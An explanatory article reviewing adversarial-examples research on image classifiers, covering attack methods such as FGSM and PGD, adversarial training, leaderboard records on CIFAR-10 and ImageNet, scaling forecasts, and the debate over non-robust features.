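# What a decade of adversarial examples research left behind beyond robustness

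## What adversarial examples are and what the research set out to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda. Someone then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for the eye to see, and the network labels the new picture as some other animal. Researchers are still studying the phenomenon, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces it with the panda example.

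Between 2013 and 2022, researchers wrote thousands of papers on making networks resist such inputs. They did not solve the problem, and Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, judge the existing defences insufficient. But the work changed how people study what networks learn, compare machine vision with human vision, and test claims of security. These changes all rest on the same few definitions and methods.

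### Definitions

An image classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a class. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ. If y is the correct class, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Researchers usually start from an image that the network already classifies correctly, so the perturbation changes the predicted class. The bars denote a norm, which measures the size of δ, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice for small colour images, each value may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

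Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains that the budget, ε, keeps the altered image close enough to the original for the same label to apply. The experimenter has to reuse the original's label because nobody has labelled the altered image. Ideally, ε would be as large as possible without making that label wrong. He calls it a misconception that the budget exists to keep the change invisible. Most of the literature measured adversarial examples defined by a budget, but Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", prefers a broader definition without one: any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, such as an apple photographed through a mesh bag.

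The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker is allowed to change, what they know and what they want. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that even research not motivated by security needs a threat model, because without one no experiment could refute a claim of robustness. The attacker may want any error or one particular wrong class. They know the whole model, including its parameters, in the "white-box" setting, but can at most query it in the "black-box" setting. Outside vision, a norm may be the wrong limit. For example, someone disguising malware can change as much of the file as they like, as long as the malware still works.

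Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried so far within the budget. This figure is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

### Following the gradient

Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the output for input x is far from the correct label y. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and a standard algorithm computes it efficiently. An attacker can use the same algorithm to compute the gradient with respect to the input while holding the parameters fixed. This gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.

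Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack of one line, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every value moves up or down by the full ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.25 made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

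Goodfellow and colleagues explained this damage with some arithmetic on linear classifiers. Take a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and decides by whether the total score is positive. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker who moves each input in the direction given by the sign of its weight gets 3,072 small contributions that all push the same way:

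3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now keep the size of every change but pick the signs at random. About half the contributions push the score up and half push it down, and only the imbalance is left over. A sum of n random plus and minus ones averages zero and typically lands about √n away from it, so the typical shift is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The ratio between the two is n/√n, which is √n, here √3,072 or about 55. Say the original image scores 0.5, which the usual logistic conversion turns into a probability of 62%. Random noise leaves that almost exactly where it was. The aligned change, made in the downward direction, takes the score to −0.46 and the probability to 39%, and the decision flips. To do the same with random signs, the attacker would have to move each value by some 440 steps on a scale that has 255. Larger images are worse off: at 224 by 224 pixels the ratio is about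 388. (Strictly, √n is a ceiling, which the ratio reaches only when all the weights have the same size.)

Two of the 2014 experiments fit this picture well. In one, a linear classifier told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, but FGSM at a budget of 0.25 raised its error to 99%. In the other, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a network on random noise gave it little protection against aligned noise. They added random noise of the full size ε to every pixel of the training images, and the network still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images.

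For deep networks, the linear account is at best a first approximation. Many of them are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and behave linearly inside each one. If the linear explanation fully held, an image and its FGSM counterpart would be in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that in practice they are not, and that the FGSM direction is significantly less linear than a random one. So the cancellation argument explains why random noise makes a poor attack, but it does not fully explain why trained deep networks react so strongly along particular directions.

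It also follows that a single large step may miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π projects any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work on this attack, starting it from a random point within the budget. If the loss had many separate peaks within the budget, PGD could get stuck on a low one. They restarted it 100,000 times on single test images and found many distinct peaks, but of very similar height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better.

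### Training on the attacks

The same paper gave the defence its standard form, a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the parameters fixed and searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, replaces the images with the attacked versions, keeping the correct labels, and makes an ordinary training update, then repeats this for the next batch. This is adversarial training, and it produces a robustly trained network. A classical theorem justifies treating the attacked images as fixed during the update. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that its conditions do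 not quite hold for these networks, but the loss still went down.

If the formula's inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change to that image can fool the network. But PGD only approximates this maximum, so a small value from PGD is evidence that the network is robust but doesn't prove it.

The quality of the inner attack mattered a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM images in 2014, cutting the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained this way overfit to the one-step attack and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

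On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, their wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. Under attack, the adversarially trained network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

### From spam filters to image networks

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) rightly dates the start of the subject to 2004 and work on spam, although histories often begin with deep networks in 2013 or 2014. In 2004, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues) described spam filtering as a game. The spammer incurs a penalty for each feature of a message they change and gains if the message gets through, and the filter's designer plans for the spammer's best move. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek) then measured how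 many words a spammer had to add to get past a filter. Adding 150 or fewer words typical of legitimate email got half of the blocked spam past either of two common kinds of filter. If the spammer could send test messages first, 30 words were enough. Lowd and Meek also showed, in *Adversarial Learning*, how an attacker without full knowledge of a linear classifier could learn enough about it to attack it.

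These filters were linear, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. By Biggio and Roli's account, one nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files looked almost impossible to evade, but their group suspected that the attack on it had been too weak. This led to the attack that Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) published in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. It follows the gradient of the classifier's score downhill and projects the sample back whenever it goes beyond a distance limit. The later PGD attack has the same basic structure. In tests on PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords, 5 to 10 additions nearly always got malware past a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade in the same test, but mainly because their scores were almost flat over large regions, which left the attack with almost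 no gradient to follow. Adding a term that pulled the sample towards legitimate files overcame much of this problem.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived at nearly the same procedure while asking a different question. They wanted to know what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen class. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected visible changes to the object or its background. Instead, the changes were almost imperceptible for every image they tried on every network they studied. On MNIST, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size left none.

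The examples also transferred, meaning that images made to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on different data. Across pairs of MNIST models, error rates on examples made for another model ranged from 2% to 87%. Still, transfer suggested that the weakness was not specific to one training run, and it meant that an attacker might not need any access to the target.

### Why people did it

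Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for studying defences. The most familiar is security. People who gain from a system's errors will look for them, as they do with malware detectors, spam filters and ad blockers. But the small-perturbation threat model fits real attackers poorly, as many in the field conceded. Goodfellow calls it a toy game and the "drosophila" of the subject, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard. Carlini and colleagues defend it by arguing that a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

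Worst-case testing is useful even when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so they almost certainly won't distinguish it from a system that never fails. A deliberate search for failures can, and if a strong search finds none, that is good evidence that the system is unlikely to fail, whether by chance or under attack.

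The remaining reason is the gap between machines and people. A network can beat human accuracy on ordinary test images yet do no better than guessing after changes that would not trouble any person, which suggests that it classifies images in a quite different way. Trusov and colleagues argue from this gap that a correct way of classifying the changed images must exist, since human perception is unaffected, and that the network has failed to learn it. They think the word "attack" is misleading. Goodfellow measures error against the right answer rather than against human perception, because people are subject to optical illusions too.

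These aims call for different experiments. Biggio and Roli point out that the smallest successful perturbation is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, but that a security test should let the attacker use the whole perturbation budget to cause the most confident error possible. In practice, whatever their motive, most researchers fixed a norm and a budget and tried to build a classifier that stayed accurate within them. Mądry and colleagues thought in 2017 that such classifiers "may be within current reach". Goodfellow had hoped for a simple method that would win the toy game and also work on all the inputs that could not be scored in it.

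## How close the research came to robust classifiers

An ordinary network classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, but none of them under attack at the usual budget of 8/255. The highest accuracy under attack that has held up for a defended network is 73.71%, and that network's clean accuracy is 93.68%. Attacks therefore make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right, even though CIFAR-10 contains only tiny photographs in ten classes.

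*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the public leaderboard that lists both networks. It tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and also accepts attacks that other people have designed against a particular entry. Each entry is ranked by the lowest score that any of these attacks has produced. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness, run an optimisation loop while classifying, or have zero gradients, because they often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

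### The record since 2018

These are the best entries on RobustBench by the end of each year, going by date of publication:

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | Adversarial training with PGD |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Extra photographs, larger network |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Extra photographs, new data augmentation |
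| 2022 | 92.23% | 66.56% | No new record |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million generated images, modified architecture |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million generated images, larger network |

The score rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020, and by about 8 over the next four years. The 2024 network still led in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first in June.

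Higher numbers have been published. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names a network with 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy as the most robust model. This network is the 2024 record holder with an added operator, MeanSparse, which damps small variations in the network's internal features. But the 75.28% is only its AutoAttack score, and an attack adapted to the operator reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the operator. MeanSparse also raised the 2023 record holder's AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack reduced its robust accuracy to 68.94%.

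Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) made the newest claim, 76.11%, in *DIGN* in November. They took a robustly trained network that scored 46.99%, froze it, inserted small trainable modules and added random noise to every input. Because the attacker cannot know which noise will be drawn, the attacker needs one perturbation that works for most draws, and looks for it by averaging the gradient over many draws. Ye and colleagues found that the gradients for different draws point in nearly unrelated directions, so estimating the average takes a lot of computation.

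They gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. There are still reasons to treat their figure as provisional, and 73.71% is the safer number for now. With the noise and the final filter removed, the modified network scored 37.38%, worse than the original network, so the gain depends on the randomness. Before they added the filter, accuracy also fell as the attacker averaged over more draws, and more draws might lower the full system's accuracy too. The defence would not qualify for RobustBench, and its clean accuracy, 82.31%, is 11 points below the leader's.

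### Where the gains came from

Most of the gains came from scale. Three entries from a single October 2020 paper roughly separate the effect of data from that of network size. All three are WideResNets, a family of image networks whose names give depth and width. With extra photographs, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 62.76% and the much larger WideResNet-70-16 65.87%. Without them, the larger network scored 57.14%. The extra data therefore added almost 9 points and the larger size about 3.

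Data matters this much partly because adversarial training overfits. Partway through training, accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall even though the training loss is still falling. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) calls generated images arguably the best remedy so far. They come from a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce pictures by removing noise a little at a time. The diffusion model can learn from the same CIFAR-10 training set as the classifier, so it needs no new photographs. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.35% accuracy on attacked test images with one million generated images, and 67.31% with 20 million and longer training. A network of similar size trained without generated images scored 55.27%.

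Researchers have mostly credited the quality of the generated images. Generated images are also easier to classify than real ones, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this may matter more.

Their own contribution is to use the inside of the diffusion model as well as its output. During adversarial training, they feed the attacked image to the classifier and a slightly noisy copy of the original to a frozen diffusion model. A small extra network translates the classifier's internal features so that they can be compared with the diffusion model's, and the training rewards similarity:

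total loss = adversarial training loss − λ · similarity(classifier features, diffusion features),

with λ set to 1.2. Without generated images, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. With 50 million generated images, a vision transformer (a different type of network) went from 71.31% to 72.03%, which is still short of the record. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best result rose from 54.88% to 56.42% at a budget of 4/255.

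A control experiment suggests that the diffusion training matters. Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% that the classifier reached without guidance from either model.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

If scale produced the gains, more scale might finish the job. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this idea and also set the current record. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. Then they fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For images of perfect quality it is

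L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. Lower-quality images raise both B and E.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between network size and data. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, and minimising L for a given amount of computing makes the best N grow as that amount to the power 0.48 and the best D as that amount to the power 0.52. With a hundred times more computing, the network should therefore be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger. By this standard, earlier record holders were too big for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network with the same amount of computing as an earlier 267-million-parameter one, and it scored 71.59%,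 against 70.69% for the larger network.

The long-run forecast is much less encouraging, with robust accuracy rising slowly and levelling off near 90%. Matching their estimate of human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. They report that the record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates across up to nine orders of magnitude, for one family of networks and one training recipe. The exact ceiling is therefore not very reliable, but the slow approach to it matches the leaderboard.

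To find out why there might be a ceiling, the researchers had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. The people got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Many of the images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong animal or vehicle. The rest showed no clear object. So changes within the 8/255 budget, which are supposed to keep the original label correct, sometimes make it wrong on images this small. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the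 human estimate to 96.46%.

The 90.46% figure comes from a small sample of three people from one research team, who looked at images built to fool a network rather than a person. It therefore doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at human vision, but it does make 100% look like the wrong target for classifiers.

### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Papers on defences usually give a robust network's clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would score. Bunzel filled this gap for 186 models in four RobustBench tracks, each with its own dataset, norm and budget. He compared every model with several references, including the best ordinary model and an ordinary network of the same architecture or a close relative. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

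| Track | Models | Against the best ordinary model | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best models often also have stronger architectures. Comparisons between models matched by architecture are more informative, though 94 of the 184 matches use a related architecture rather than the same one, and only 10 of the CIFAR-100 matches are exact.

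The most robust models have also improved more than averages show. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary score of 99.5%. The gap is smaller between similar architectures. The 2023 WideResNet-70-16 reached 93.25%, and Bunzel's nearest ordinary match scores 95.34%. However, the robust network trained on 50 million generated images that the ordinary one did not have, so robustness probably reduces clean accuracy by more than those two points. Combining an ordinary network with a robust one can also recover clean accuracy. One such mixture on RobustBench has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy.

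The best classifiers are much further from robust on harder datasets. Bunzel reports top robust scores of 44.78% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 62.12% on ImageNet with half the perturbation budget used for CIFAR. Both scores come from MeanSparse networks tested with AutoAttack, so an attack adapted to those networks may lower them too.

### Changes outside the budget

A robust accuracy figure applies to one norm and one budget, and it falls gradually as the budget grows. The vision transformer that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline classifies 94.35% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, 91.10% at a budget of 2/255 and 71.31% at 8/255. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that accuracy drops to almost zero at a large enough budget, for networks with and without an additional defence. Any classifier must eventually fail, because a large enough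 budget lets the attacker replace the image with a different one.

Accuracy falls further when the attack uses a different norm from the one used in training. The 2023 WideResNet-70-16, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, scores 69.78% against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, compared with 84.97% for the same architecture trained against ℓ2 attacks. Attacks that change a few pixels by any amount reduce accuracy even more. In the *SparsePGD Poster*, two ℓ∞-trained networks with clean accuracies of 87.4% and 84.6% scored 5.3% and 6.7% when the attacker could change any 20 of the 1,024 pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) confirms the collapse with a newer attack, and reports that a network trained specifically on such attacks still classifies about a third of its images correctly under them.

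Robustly trained networks can do worse than ordinary ones on image changes they weren't trained to handle. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, and three robustly trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the full collection of common corruptions that includes fog, blur and noise.

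Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, dropped the limit on how much an image could change. They tested 36 models, most of which had no adversarial training, on coloured geometric masks, inserted objects, artistic styles and other visible changes. The best, a large model called DINOv2-G, misclassified 10.3% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Networks they trained on masked images learned to cope with masks of new shapes but not of new colours. Six people who sorted masked images into ten classes stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty.

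### A missed goal or a partial success

Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, said in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that the field had made "very limited progress on this one small problem". The scores up to 2020 had made him fairly optimistic, because extrapolating them gave about 90% by the time of the talk, but they levelled off. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are still "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

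The problem was meant to be hard. The attacker knows every parameter and may alter every pixel, and Carlini himself accepts that robustness to such an attacker may have been too much to ask. Even so, accuracy under these attacks has risen from 0% to almost 74%. The best network now reaches about four-fifths of the human accuracy estimated by Bartoldson and colleagues, whether or not the invalid images are counted. This is real progress, and the tests are far stronger than those of 2017.

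But 44 of those 74 points came from the first step, adversarial training itself. The other 30 took about six more years and an enormous increase in data and computing. Researchers have still not reached the stated goal of a classifier that keeps its accuracy under small changes. They are even further from Goodfellow's larger hope that methods which won the toy game would also work outside it, because fog or 20 altered pixels can still fool these networks. Bartoldson and colleagues, who have pushed scale further than anyone else on the leaderboard, do not expect more scale to close the gap. They call for more efficient training methods, and for attacks that leave the original label correct.

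## Patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explained this drop with a small mathematical model in which any very accurate classifier has to rely on patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. A year later, the same group argued more broadly that networks are fragile because real photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the label.

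### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y the rest of the time. With the numbers chosen here, there are also 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.03·y and variance 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03·y, and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely more on the weak features than on the strong one.

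If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label, the mean of the average moves from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The shift is small compared with the spread of each weak feature, which is 1, but the weak features are now distributed exactly as they would be if the label were the opposite. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

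Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can maximize both clean and robust accuracy. If its clean accuracy is 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. For example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of ordinary inputs, while the strong feature is wrong on 5%. So when the two kinds of feature disagree, the classifier can follow the strong one at most a fifth of the time. The attacker makes them disagree on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right, and the classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the ordinary disagreements. It therefore gets at most a fifth of them right, which limits its robust accuracy to 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

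More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution. Under this model, adversarial examples should also transfer, because two classifiers trained on separate samples will rely on the same weak features.

The proof shows that such a trade-off can exist, but not that photographs have one. In the proof's setting, no classifier is both very accurate and robust, whereas people seem to be roughly both when they classify photographs. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. In their experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed images when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST digits, but reduced it with the full training sets.

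### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the idea into general definitions. A feature is any function f that takes an image and returns a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, it is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

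It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget:

average of [ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature is correlated with the label on ordinary inputs, but an attack can make that correlation negative. In the Tsipras model, an attack reduces the strong feature's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.84 and that of the scaled average of the weak features from 0.95 to −0.95. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness without an attack, so it does not favor the robust feature.

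Ilyas and colleagues also worked out why fragile features can get such large weights. Suppose the two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same variances. If the features vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean in the first class divided by its variance. Suppose one feature has mean 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with variance 1, and another has means 0.1 and −0.1, with variance 0.0025. Their weights are 1 and 40. The second feature predicts the class better because its means lie two standard deviations from zero rather than one. But a shift of only 0.2 moves it from one class's mean to the other's, while the first feature needs a shift of 2.

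In this setting, training against small ℓ2 attacks makes the classifier act as if each feature varied more than it does. It replaces the true variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. If 1/λ is 0.1, for instance, the weights change from 1 and 40 to 0.84 and 0.85. Adversarial training has taken away nearly all the extra weight of the fragile feature, along with some of the accuracy that came from it.

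### Two altered datasets

These definitions matter little unless real photographs have useful, non-robust features. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate the robust ones from the non-robust ones. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier, and they treated the numbers that go into it as the network's features.

For their first experiment, they built a "robust" version of the CIFAR-10 training set. They began with a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training photograph, they picked another one at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps, until the network's features for it were close to those for the original. The new image got the original's label. Everything else in it came from a random photograph and so had nothing to do with the label. Then they trained a new network on these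 images in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested it on normal photographs:

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2, 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from a robustly trained network's features | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
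| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The last row is the control, and it shows that the rebuilding alone does not make a network robust. The new network in the third row had a good part of the first network's robustness, even though only the images had changed. Ilyas and colleagues got the same result when the new network had a different architecture. So ordinary training does not have to produce fragile networks, and their fragility must depend partly on the data.

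In the second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each photograph slightly, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that an ordinary network classified it as something else, then labelled it as that class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might still look like a dog but have the label "frog". To a person, the whole training set looks wrongly labelled. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

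With the wrong classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals. Since the visible content no longer matched the labels, the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations.

They also ran a stricter version, in which every class got the label of the next class on the list, so dogs were labelled "frog" and frogs "horse". The visible content therefore predicted the training labels, but a network that relied on it would call every dog in the test set a frog. The new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time. When a robustly trained network guided the perturbations instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%, which fits the idea that robust networks don't use the fragile patterns.

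This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted dataset. The architectures that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

### Leakage, bugs and wrong labels

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) reports that every attempt at replication succeeded. Commenters Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the relabelled-dataset experiment from scratch. They disagreed with the original authors mainly about what the results meant.

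Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. After random relabelling, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats, whose feature the attack raises to 1.1, and half are dogs, whose feature it raises to −0.9. The average is 0.1, so a network can learn a weak link between the feature and the correct label. To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. With randomly chosen labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the real test set, and a more complex classifier might find more leakage. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, which appears to be the figure for ImageNet animals. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage may matter more than his comparison suggests.

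With shifted labels, though, Goh's classifier got only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. In that dataset every cat has the same wrong label, and a change of 0.1 is too small to reverse a feature of size 1. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues said they had built the shifted dataset largely to rule out leakage. Goh agreed that this version supports their thesis, so the 43.7% is better evidence than the 63.3%.

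Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful patterns at all. His attack changes an image so that one network sees the target class, while ten other networks trained on the same data still see the original class:

minimise L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, original class).

Here f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled f 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But when Nakkiran tested the images on a newly trained network, it assigned them to the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD images.

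Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both attacks. The table shows how often the new network gave the correct label and the shifted one, with the original result in the top row:

| Attack used on the training images | Budget | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, original experiment | ℓ2, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary PGD | ℓ2, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
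| Ordinary PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring attack | ℓ2, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Non-transferring attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing useful from the non-transferring perturbations and learned the visible content instead. Engstrom and colleagues stress that their network learned the fragile patterns better than the visible ones. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version, the network learned the visible patterns better, so this preference depends on the details of the experiment. In every PGD row, however, the network did far better than the roughly 2.5% it scored without fragile patterns.

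Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data has no fragile patterns. He trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule solves this task even if an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9. The network was also robust after a single pass through the data. But once it had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its answer on almost every test image.

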